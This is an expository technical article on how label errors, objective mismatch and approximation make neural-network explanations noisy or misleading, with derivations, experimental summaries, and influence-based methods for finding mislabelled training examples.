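# Noisy and misleading explanations from neural networks: label errors, objective mismatch and poor approximation

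## What an explanation of a neural network claims, and where errors enter

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "bird", through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer, and there are usually too many for anyone to work out from them why a particular photograph produced "bird". An explanation method takes a trained network, and usually one input, and returns a human-readable account of the output, such as a picture with the important pixels highlighted, a ranking of the entries in a loan application, or a sentence of prose. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) lists debugging, checking for bias and assigning blame after a failure among the uses of such accounts.

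All of those uses depend on the explanation being right. It can be wrong because the training examples were mislabeled, because training rewarded accurate answers without constraining the explanation, or because the explanation method only approximates the network.

### Training a bird-or-dog classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small eight-layer network to tell birds from dogs in photographs. It was 94% accurate on photographs held back from training.

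Supervised training of this sort starts from a stack of inputs for which people have already supplied the answers. Each photograph is an input, and the word "bird" or "dog" attached to it is its label. For each photograph the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose the logits for some photograph are 2 for "bird" and 0 for "dog". Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. (Adebayo and colleagues used a sigmoid, which for two classes comes to the same thing.)

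A loss function measures how badly the probabilities fit the label, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled class. With the label "bird", the loss here is 0.13. If somebody typed "dog" by mistake, the same photograph with the same logits would have a loss of 2.13. The training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. The mistyped label therefore shifts the weights in the wrong direction, and by more than the correct label would have.

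That calculation uses only the probabilities and the labels, not the part of the photograph that produced each probability. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this by training a second version of the classifier on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animal in them, it distinguished the two with 97% accuracy. Sky had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't reliably connected to it elsewhere.

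### The main kinds of explanation

Most methods are post-hoc, which means they are applied after training to a network that wasn't designed to be explainable. A large share of these are feature attributions, which score each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the output. For images, the scores form a heat map, or saliency map. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes feature attribution and two related methods in the same mathematical framework. One of these scores the training examples, and the other scores the network's internal components.

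The oldest attribution for deep image networks is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c(I)}{\partial I}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $I_0$ is the photograph in question. Each entry of $w$ tells how fast the logit changes as one pixel value changes, and the map shows its absolute size (for colour images, the largest of the three channels). They worked with logits because the probability of "bird" can also rise through a mere fall in the dog logit, a reason they gave for a sister technique that synthesises a typical image of a class. The gradient amounts to replacing the network with a straight-line approximation around one photograph. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that a change to a single pixel may produce a very different map.

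Gradients also miss features that have already had their full effect. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this case to argue for integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for photographs, a black image) to the actual input $x$:

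$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the rest, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Completeness does not mean that the scores show how the output would respond to a further change in the input. Here the input of 2 has a positive score, but raising it further does not change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for complete and linear methods in general, a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

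A local surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network near one input, and people interpret it instead of the network. LIME is the best-known method for building one.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a network, the calculation adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in output when it is added. SHAP is the usual software for estimating these values. They can differ from integrated gradients even when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the smaller input, while a Shapley calculation splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either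 result is somewhat subjective.

Other explanations use concepts instead of pixels. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people named in advance, such as "has a beak", and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activations as a sum of a few learned features, which researchers then name.

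Finally, a language model can write out its reasons in prose, before or after its answer. Of the explanations on this list, these read the most like a person's, which creates a separate problem.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the network computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. For the classifier that learned sky and bamboo, a map that outlined the bird would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the sky, which would look like a malfunction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may get a question wrong and still give a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

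Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, will take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot show whether the explanations are faithful, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Measuring whether explanations help people at a task cannot show this either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

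The newest methods have the same weakness. Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's internal activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. This description is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful, and the paper insists on checks that could refute it.

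There is no settled way to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have only proxies for it, which depend on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts across tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) works through a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for generating the notices that follow an adverse decision, and argues that an evaluator has to specify and justify which comparisons count. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will deviate from the model on some inputs.

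### What the network computes and what is true of the world

A person may use a heat map to learn what the network computes or to learn about the world the training data came from. Even a completely faithful map can be useful for one of these purposes and misleading for the other.

Adebayo and colleagues ran fifteen attribution methods on the classifier that had learned to rely on sky and bamboo, and compared the maps with reference maps for a network that relies on the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 when the reference took its pattern from the background's own attribution. Against a stricter reference that put all weight on the background, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. The maps therefore correctly show, with varying precision, that this network responds to sky. They would mislead a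 reader who concluded that sky is part of what makes something a bird, because an animal's surroundings don't determine whether it is a bird.

Readers know enough about birds to avoid that mistake, but they know much less about gene measurements or hospital records and may be consulting the explanation to learn about them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, built one test case for explaining a model and another for learning about the world. A refused loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the researchers trained a model on loan records and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell far faster when the ranking came from a version of Shapley values that credits only features the model uses. For the question about the world, they simulated a drug response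 that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. A version that spreads credit among correlated features recovered more of the 40. The same version gave body mass index some of the credit for a mortality prediction by a model that had no access to it, which is wrong as a description of the model but may be useful for learning about the data.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. That seems right, but an attribution that shares credit still does not identify causes. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the scores become causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and the data satisfy even less often. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that advice can therefore improve a model's output without improving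 the real outcome. The loan applicant may learn how to lower their predicted risk but remain just as likely to default.

### Where errors enter between the data and the reader

Producing an explanation of a neural network involves labelling examples, training the network to minimise a loss on them, and applying an explanation method to the trained network. Errors can enter at each step, because the labels can be wrong, the loss can differ from the intended objective, and the explanation can approximate the network poorly.

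Errors first enter through the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels on 10% of the bird and dog training photographs, and the resulting network reached 88% accuracy on the test set. They then compared its explanation maps for the mislabelled photographs with those from a network trained on the correct labels. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods, so someone looking through the maps would have had little chance of spotting the bad labels. Such a map may well be faithful to the network, but it does not show that the network learned partly from wrong labels.

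The idea of an error in the objective goes back to Lipton. He observed that the standard scores for supervised learning are calculated from only predictions and correct labels, so people who want an interpretation as well as a good score must want something the score doesn't measure. He argued that this demand arises from a mismatch between the formal objective, predictive performance on test data, and the real consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but cannot easily write ethics or legality into a loss function.

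His most telling example is a model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The prediction was accurate, but a hospital that used it to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

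Lipton used the mismatch to explain why people want explanations. A small extension of his argument is that the mismatch also causes errors in them. If the loss contains no term for the network's reasons, training does not push those reasons towards the ones a reader would assume, and a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would present asthma as protective. Adding a reward for good-looking explanations does not obviously help. Lipton cautioned that optimising explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are misleading but plausible.

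Approximation errors enter last, when an explanation method replaces the network with something simpler, such as a linear approximation around one input, a surrogate model or an average over a sample. The explanation may then be false even if the network is sound.

These errors look much alike to someone reading an explanation. A strange heat map might come from a strange network or from a poor explanation method. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish these two causes from each other or from side effects of altering the image, so they judged methods by axioms instead. Axioms constrain the method, however, and do not correct bad labels or a mismatched objective.

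### Noisy explanations and misleading ones

Noisy explanations also vary between training runs that produce equally good networks. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that the gradient maps of deep networks differ when the only change is the random seed or a single training example. In tests on tabular data in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 87% of 435 pairs of features swapped rank in more than a tenth of comparisons between retrained neural networks, against 37% for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees. A control experiment held one network fixed and varied only the samples used by SHAP, the explanation method. Variation between networks was about eight times as large as this sampling noise.

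Much of the noise in explanations therefore comes from the networks themselves. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where comparably accurate models assign an input to the same class based on different evidence. Two conflicting explanations may then each be faithful to their own network, and *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) accordingly treats instability as a failure in some settings and as desirable in others. In either case, instability is a problem for readers who want to use explanations to learn about the world. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) found that even the order of feature importance can differ between equally accurate models, and that finite data alone cannot show which model reflects the truth.

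A misleading explanation is stable and wrong. Stability is easy to achieve. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) remarks that a method that returned the same explanation for every input would score perfectly on stability, however wrong the explanation was. Haufe and colleagues describe a less artificial case. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure and is unrelated to age, while blood pressure rises with age. An accurate model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Because the relationship between age and blood pressure is stable, a method may highlight age every time, and a doctor may repeatedly conclude that age carries information about the disease.

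Retraining a network and comparing the explanations will expose noise, and averaging explanations over several networks may reduce it, but neither does much to correct a misleading explanation. If ten networks were trained on images of birds against the sky, their explanations would most likely all highlight the sky, and the average would highlight it too, with less noise.

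## How wrong training labels change what a network learns and what its explanations show

Some labeling mistakes are random, as when a tired annotator occasionally presses the wrong key, whatever the photograph shows. Others cluster in blurry photographs or in data from a careless supplier. In theory, random mistakes have surprisingly little effect on an explanation, though they have more in practice. Clustered mistakes can change an explanation even in theory.

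### Random errors with unlimited data

Suppose that a photograph shows a bird with probability $p$, and that each label flips with probability $e$, regardless of the photograph. The label is "bird" if the animal is a bird and the label survived, or if the animal is a dog and the label flipped. The probability of the label "bird" is therefore

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) gives the result for any number of classes. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited training data minimises its loss by outputting $q$ instead of $p$. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, its probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, $q$ exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does, so the network still chooses the same class as it would with correct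 labels.

Oyen and colleagues were concerned with accuracy. The next step, from probabilities to gradients, is an original derivation and not a published result, and it holds only for this ideal network with unlimited data. It uses the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which in a two-class network is the bird logit minus the dog logit. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to $p$ is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, and the gradient of $q$ is $(1-2e)$ times the gradient of $p$, so

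$$\nabla \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{(1-2e)\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}\;\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction on the right shrinks the gradient at every pixel of the photograph by the same factor, so the saliency map gets dimmer but keeps its pattern. Rescaling each map to a fixed brightness range, as Adebayo and colleagues did before comparing theirs, removes the difference.

The amount of dimming depends heavily on how clear the photograph is. With a tenth of the labels flipped:

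| True probability $p$ | Learned probability $q$ | True log-odds | Learned log-odds | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.08 |

The wrong labels limit the log-odds to about 2.2, and near that limit the output barely changes when the input does. Each gradient map still shows which pixels matter most in its own photograph, but comparing gradients between photographs is misleading. Clear photographs are near the limit and have lost most of their gradient, so a researcher who averages gradients over a dataset to find the most important features will give too much weight to the ambiguous photographs.

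Integrated gradients can rank features wrongly even within a single photograph, because the factor changes with $p$ along the path from the black image to the real one. Suppose that, as the image brightens, the network first responds to the beak, which raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, and then to the wings, which raise it from 0.9 to 0.99. With correct labels, the wings score 2.40 and the beak 2.20. With a tenth of the labels flipped, the wings score 0.59 and the beak 1.52, so the ranking reverses. Applying the method to the probability instead of the log-odds avoids this, because $q$ is a straight-line function of $p$ and every score is multiplied by the same $1-2e$.

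At $e = 0.5$ the factor is zero and the labels are random, like the fully scrambled labels used in some checks on explanation methods. Above 0.5 the factor is negative and the network learns the opposite of the truth. Oyen and colleagues call this threshold the tipping point. For $c$ classes, with errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, it is $(c-1)/c$, or 90% for ten classes. If all the errors in each class go to one wrong class, the tipping point can fall to 50% regardless of the number of classes. In their experiments, small networks trained on synthetic data behaved much as the theory predicts.

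When error rates differ between the classes, the decisions change more than the maps. If annotators mislabel a fifth of the birds and none of the dogs, then $q = 0.8p$. The gradient again keeps its direction, but the network now predicts "dog" unless $p$ is above 0.625.

### Memorising the wrong labels

With unlimited data, every kind of photograph would appear many times, mostly with the right label. In a real training set, each photograph usually appears once, with one label. The training loss is then lowest if the network predicts that label with complete confidence, even when the label is wrong, and large networks have enough capacity to do so.

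*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) works out how this happens in a two-layer network. Each of its artificial training examples has two parts. One is a signal that the whole class shares, comparable to the shape of a bird. The other is a random pattern unique to the example, comparable to the arrangement of twigs behind that particular bird. The analysis tracks one coefficient, $\gamma$, for how strongly the network has learned the signal, and another, $\rho_i$, for how strongly it has memorised the random pattern in example $i$. Averaged over the network's units, its score in favour of the recorded label is roughly

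$$\gamma + \rho_i \ \text{ if the label is correct,} \qquad \rho_i - \gamma \ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

The minus sign is there because the signal in a mislabelled bird still favours "bird".

Early in training $\gamma$ is larger, because most examples reinforce the shared signal and each random pattern occurs only once. The network assigns every example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones.

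Later in training, the mislabelled examples gain influence. The force an example exerts on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives its label. For the earlier photograph, with logits of 2 for "bird" and 0 for "dog", that is 0.12 with the correct label and 0.88 with the mistyped one. As the network grows more confident, the correctly labelled examples exert almost no force and the mislabelled ones exert more. The mislabelled examples cannot erase much of the signal, because the correctly labelled ones would exert more force again as it weakened. The loss therefore keeps falling mainly because $\rho_i$ grows. For a fixed share of the mislabelled examples, $\rho_i$ eventually overtakes $\gamma$, and the network outputs the wrong label because it recognises the twigs.

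The paper proves that the error rate on new examples is then at least half the smaller of the two flip rates, if those examples contain random patterns similar to the ones in training. Stopping training at the end of the early stage keeps the error very low. Nobody can calculate that moment for a real network, so the paper recommends the common practice of stopping when accuracy on held-out data peaks.

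It also looked for the two stages in real images. VGG, a standard image network, learned to tell airplanes from automobiles using labels that each had a 20% chance of being flipped. Its accuracy on the mislabelled images, scored against their wrong labels, fell at first and then climbed to 100%. SHAP maps for such images highlighted wings and car outlines after 1 and 41 passes through the data, but after 81 and 121 passes they were messy and included patches of background.

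If the analysis is right, the late SHAP maps are a fair picture of a network that had come to rely on background detail, although someone who saw only those maps might blame SHAP. But the evidence from the maps is weak, because there are only a few and they were judged by eye. The proof covers only random label errors and a two-layer network.

An earlier study by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, found a related change by looking at frequency bands instead of individual pixels. The researchers split images into eight bands, from low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They fed a network every combination of bands and used Shapley values to measure how much each band contributed to correct predictions. They then trained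 three kinds of image network on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of objects, after replacing between 20% and 100% of the labels with random ones.

Networks trained on clean labels relied more on some frequency bands than others. As the share of random labels rose, the attributed importance spread more evenly across the bands. Luo and colleagues conclude that label noise makes networks use more fragile, high-frequency features, which would fit with networks memorising labels through incidental details.

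In the study's control experiment, networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also showed an even spread. Because the method rescales each profile before comparing it with others, it cannot easily distinguish a network that relies on fine detail from one that has learned little of use. When all the labels are random, it seems more likely that the network has learned little of use.

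### Errors tied to a feature

If the chance of a labelling error depends on the photograph, $e$ has a gradient of its own. Applying the product rule to the formula for $q$ gives

$$\nabla q = (1-2e)\,\nabla p + (1-2p)\,\nabla e$$

The first term is the same as before. The second adds any feature that predicts where the annotators made mistakes, even one unrelated to birds or dogs.

Suppose one agency supplied some of the photographs, all with its watermark in the corner, and mislabelled 30% of them. Birds and dogs carry the watermark equally often, and every other label is correct. For a clear bird, with $p = 0.99$, the ideal network outputs 0.99 without the watermark and 0.70 with it. The watermark lowers the log-odds from 4.60 to 0.83, so an attribution that compares the two versions correctly gives it a score of $-3.77$. On a clear dog, the watermark instead raises the probability of "bird"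 from 0.01 to 0.30.

That explanation describes the network accurately but is misleading about the world, because watermarks have no connection to species and the score comes from the agency's careless labeling. More data of the same kind would not help, because this calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. If the agency had only mislabeled birds as dogs, and never dogs as birds, the watermark would have become a shortcut for "dog". Concept labels such as "has a beak" can be wrong in the same systematic way.

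However, a highlighted watermark does not prove that the network learned to use it. *Feature salience* (2026) describes experiments with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one setting a watermark was informative about the class, in another it was equally common in both classes, and in a third it appeared only in the test images. The paper's full title states its conclusion that salience, not "task-informativeness", drives explanations. An investigator should therefore compare the map with one from a network trained without the watermark before blaming the labels.

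Label errors tied to features also reduce accuracy at lower error rates than random errors do. Oyen and colleagues compared several patterns of error on synthetic data, including errors concentrated near the true boundary between classes and errors concentrated far from it. Errors far from the boundary did the most harm, and accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. The network's predictions were already uncertain near the boundary, but mistakes among clear examples can create a new boundary where none should exist. The researchers expect real annotators to err mostly on ambiguous cases, such as blurry images or patients with contradictory test results. Those errors would usually do less harm, but a careless supplier or a faulty labeling rule could produce the more harmful pattern.

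### Adding label noise to a toxicity model

One of the few experiments that raise label noise in steps and track the explanations comes from chemistry. *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (Hartog, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) had compared eight explanation methods on a model that predicts toxicity from a molecule's formula written as a string of characters. The same molecule can be written as several different strings, and the explanations were inconsistent between them.

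In *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, Khasanova and Tetko (2026) asked whether the methods or the model was to blame. Tetko was also an author of the earlier paper. They first trained a network on a task with exact answers, recognising chemical groups such as hydroxyl in the string, and it did this perfectly.

The researchers then trained the network on 7,255 compounds with results from the Ames test, a laboratory test of whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria. The network's ROC-AUC was 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of ranking a randomly chosen mutagenic compound above a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

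Next they flipped 0, 5, 15, 25, 35, 40 or 50% of the training labels at random and trained a network on each version. For every molecule they compared the attributions from five methods by cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of scores have the same pattern. Agreement weakened gradually as the score fell, and then much faster once it reached about 0.65. Khasanova and Tetko call this an explainability cliff. (The abstract describes the 0.65 as accuracy, but it is the ROC-AUC.)

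One example molecule contains an epoxide, a strained three-atom ring known to cause mutations. When the ROC-AUC was 0.85, the attribution scores from integrated gradients and two related methods were almost entirely on the ring. At 0.66, all five methods still highlighted the ring, but the scores were weaker and spread to a carbon atom outside it. The derivation for random label flips predicts the weaker scores but not the spread, which presumably comes from the limited number of molecules.

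The drop in agreement came only from pairs of methods that included occlusion, which blanks out one character at a time, or Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the network's convolutional layers. Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, which all trace the output back through the network in similar ways, stayed in close agreement at every noise level, even at 50%, where the labels contained no information about toxicity. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that they have found real chemistry.

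Khasanova and Tetko infer that disagreement between methods comes primarily from unreliable models, not from the methods. Their own distances only partly support this:

| Comparison | Chemical groups (ROC-AUC 1.0) | Toxicity, clean labels (ROC-AUC 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.18 |

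The explanation methods agreed slightly less for the perfect network than for the imperfect one. Khasanova and Tetko attribute the distance between Grad-CAM and the other methods to Grad-CAM's design, since it stops before the network's final layers and discards negative contributions. They also rescaled every list of scores to run from 0 to 1 before computing the distances, which makes the distances harder to interpret. Two unrelated lists of random numbers spread evenly over that range would have a cosine distance of about 0.25, so a distance of 0.21 does not clearly indicate agreement.

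When Khasanova and Tetko repeated the experiment with data on whether compounds cross from the blood into the brain, the decline was less abrupt and covered a wider range of scores, so 0.65 should not be taken as a general safety threshold either.

In the same study, the researchers systematically altered the labels for one toxic group of atoms, and the explanations became unstable mainly for molecules with that group. This smaller result may matter more in practice, because an overall score could be good even when the explanations for one family of compounds are unreliable.

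### Why a mislabelled photograph can have a normal heat map

All these experiments concern the network as a whole, but someone cleaning a dataset wants to know whether the heat map for a particular photograph reveals that its label is wrong. In the most direct test, the bird-and-dog experiment, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, about 860 of 8,600. The maps for the mislabelled photographs still looked much like those from a network trained on correct labels, with similarity scores of 0.73 or more.

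Those scores come from the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. In another experiment in the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues computed gradient maps for small pictures of clothes, using one network trained on clothes and another trained on handwritten digits. The average SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.70, although the correlation between their rankings of the pixels was almost zero. SSIM is therefore a crude measure, and maps with an SSIM of 0.73 might still differ greatly. Their visual similarity still matters, because people inspect heat maps by eye.

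It is also unclear how many of the wrong labels the network learned. It scored 93.2% on its training photographs (the appendix gives 94.2%). If that score measures agreement with the recorded labels, a network that had learned none of the wrong ones could have scored at most 90%, so this network must have memorised at least about a third of them. It may not have learned the rest.

If the network did not learn the wrong label on a photograph of a bird, its map for that photograph should be normal. The network still classifies the photograph as a bird, for the same reasons as any other photograph of a bird, and computing the map after training does not use the label.

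Memorised labels are harder to account for, but they could plausibly leave few visible traces for two reasons. First, many maps show only the size of each pixel's effect. In a two-class network, the evidence for "dog" is the evidence for "bird" with the sign reversed, so the network could change its answer without changing such a map. Second, the incidental detail that identifies a single photograph may be spread thinly over thousands of pixels. Each pixel would then add very little to the map, and the brightest part would still be the outline of the animal, which the network needs for all the other photographs. The messy maps of airplanes and cars from late in training suggest that memorisation does sometimes become visible, perhaps when training continues for long enough.

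The evidence on this point is thin. It consists mainly of one small bird-and-dog classifier from 2020 and a few SHAP images from 2025, both using randomly flipped labels. Neither experiment tested label errors that depend on a feature, although the derivation suggests that such a feature should appear in the explanation map.

Even then, a watermark that is bright on the map would look the same whether the labels were wrong or the agency photographed more dogs than birds. The prediction is often a better clue than the map, and participants in the paper's user study mostly relied on it when they rejected a network trained on wrong labels. Influence scores, which rate training examples instead of pixels, also looked promising in a preliminary trial on 50 examples.

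## Tracing a bad explanation to mislabelled training examples

A heat map divides a prediction among the parts of one photograph. To find wrong labels, it makes more sense to divide the prediction among the training examples, because labels are attached to whole examples rather than to pixels.

The obvious way is to train the network again without one example and see what changes. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, write this leave-one-out value as

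$$\nu(z) = U(D) - U(D \setminus \{z\})$$

where $D$ is the training set, $z$ is one example, and $U$ is the accuracy on validation data after training on the set in brackets. Harmful examples have negative values. Scoring 50,000 images this way takes 50,000 extra training runs.

Leave-one-out can also miss wrong labels that come in groups. The simplest nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. Suppose there are three training photographs, all of birds, and in order of similarity to a new bird their labels are "dog", "dog" and "bird". Removing either mislabelled photograph leaves the prediction at "dog", so both have a leave-one-out value of zero. Shapley values, which average an example's effect over subsets of the training data, are −1/6 for each wrong label and +1/3 for the correct one. Exact Shapley values for a neural network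 would require training on every possible subset, so Jia and colleagues substitute a nearest-neighbour classifier, for which they derive exact values.

### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without retraining the model. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ training examples, and give example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\alpha$. At the new minimum, the gradients must cancel:

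$$\nabla L(\theta) + \alpha\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ gives the rate at which the weights move, $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. The chain rule then turns the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on a test example $z_j$. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give the result as

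$$I(i,j) = -\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right measures how the training example's loss changes with the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions that the rest of the data constrains less. The gradient on the left measures how that change affects the test loss. A positive $I$ means that giving $z_i$ more weight in training would raise the test loss. Removing the example corresponds to $\alpha = -1/n$, so the predicted change in test loss is $-I/n$.

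ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang approximated the calculation using an amount of computation proportional to the number of examples times the number of weights. Jia and colleagues still considered this a lot of computation for large networks.

### Self-influence and TracIn

If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the same example, the formula gives its self-influence, which measures how much the network's fit to that example's label depends on the example itself. The network would classify a correctly labelled bird as a bird even without training on it, because the training set contains thousands of other birds. But if a bird is labelled "dog", that example is often the main reason the network fits the label, so its self-influence is high.

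In the network's final layer, an example's gradient is proportional to the error in its predicted probability. For the earlier photograph, that error was 0.12 with the correct label and 0.88 with the mistyped one. Self-influence scales with the square of the gradient, so if the Hessian is the same, the wrong label makes the photograph's self-influence roughly 55 times as large.

Ranking a dataset by self-influence has the practical advantage of requiring no verified labels. But a correctly labelled penguin in a collection of garden birds will also rank high if it is the only support for its own label. Conversely, a mislabelled example can score too low once the network has memorised its label, because the error on that example is then close to zero and so is the gradient. The curvature shrinks as well, which in principle compensates, but practical implementations limit this effect by adding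 a constant to the Hessian to keep it invertible.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian and uses the history of training instead. One training step on $z_i$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss on $z_j$ by about $\eta$ times the inner product of their gradients. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, describe the method, it adds up these products over saved copies of the network:

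$$\text{TracIn}(i,j) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t)^\top \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$$

The self-influence version is a weighted sum of an example's squared gradient lengths across saved copies of the network. A mislabelled example still has a large gradient in copies from before the network memorised the wrong label, so the sum can reveal the error if those early copies were saved.

### Finding randomly flipped labels

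Li and colleagues randomly flipped between 5% and 40% of the labels on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained ResNet-18 on them. They set aside another 5,000 images with verified labels, and ranked the training images by how much each appeared to harm predictions on those 5,000.

The researchers compared TracIn with LiSSA, which approximates the inverse-Hessian formula, and GradSim, which takes inner products of gradients at the final weights only. They also varied the measure of harm. The usual measure is the loss on the trusted images. The alternatives were the logit of the correct class and the margin by which that logit exceeds the highest other logit.

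The results below are for a dataset with 20% of its labels wrong. The first figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.20 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The percentage is the share of wrong labels among the top-ranked tenth of images.

| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.40 (51%) | 0.35 (39%) | 0.40 (51%) |
| TracIn | 0.35 (54%) | 0.60 (83%) | 0.47 (70%) |
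| LiSSA | 0.54 (65%) | 0.42 (49%) | 0.59 (78%) |

Loss was the worst choice for TracIn, for which the logit was always best. For LiSSA, loss was the second-best choice, though it was the best when 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong. For GradSim, it was best or nearly tied for best at every noise rate.

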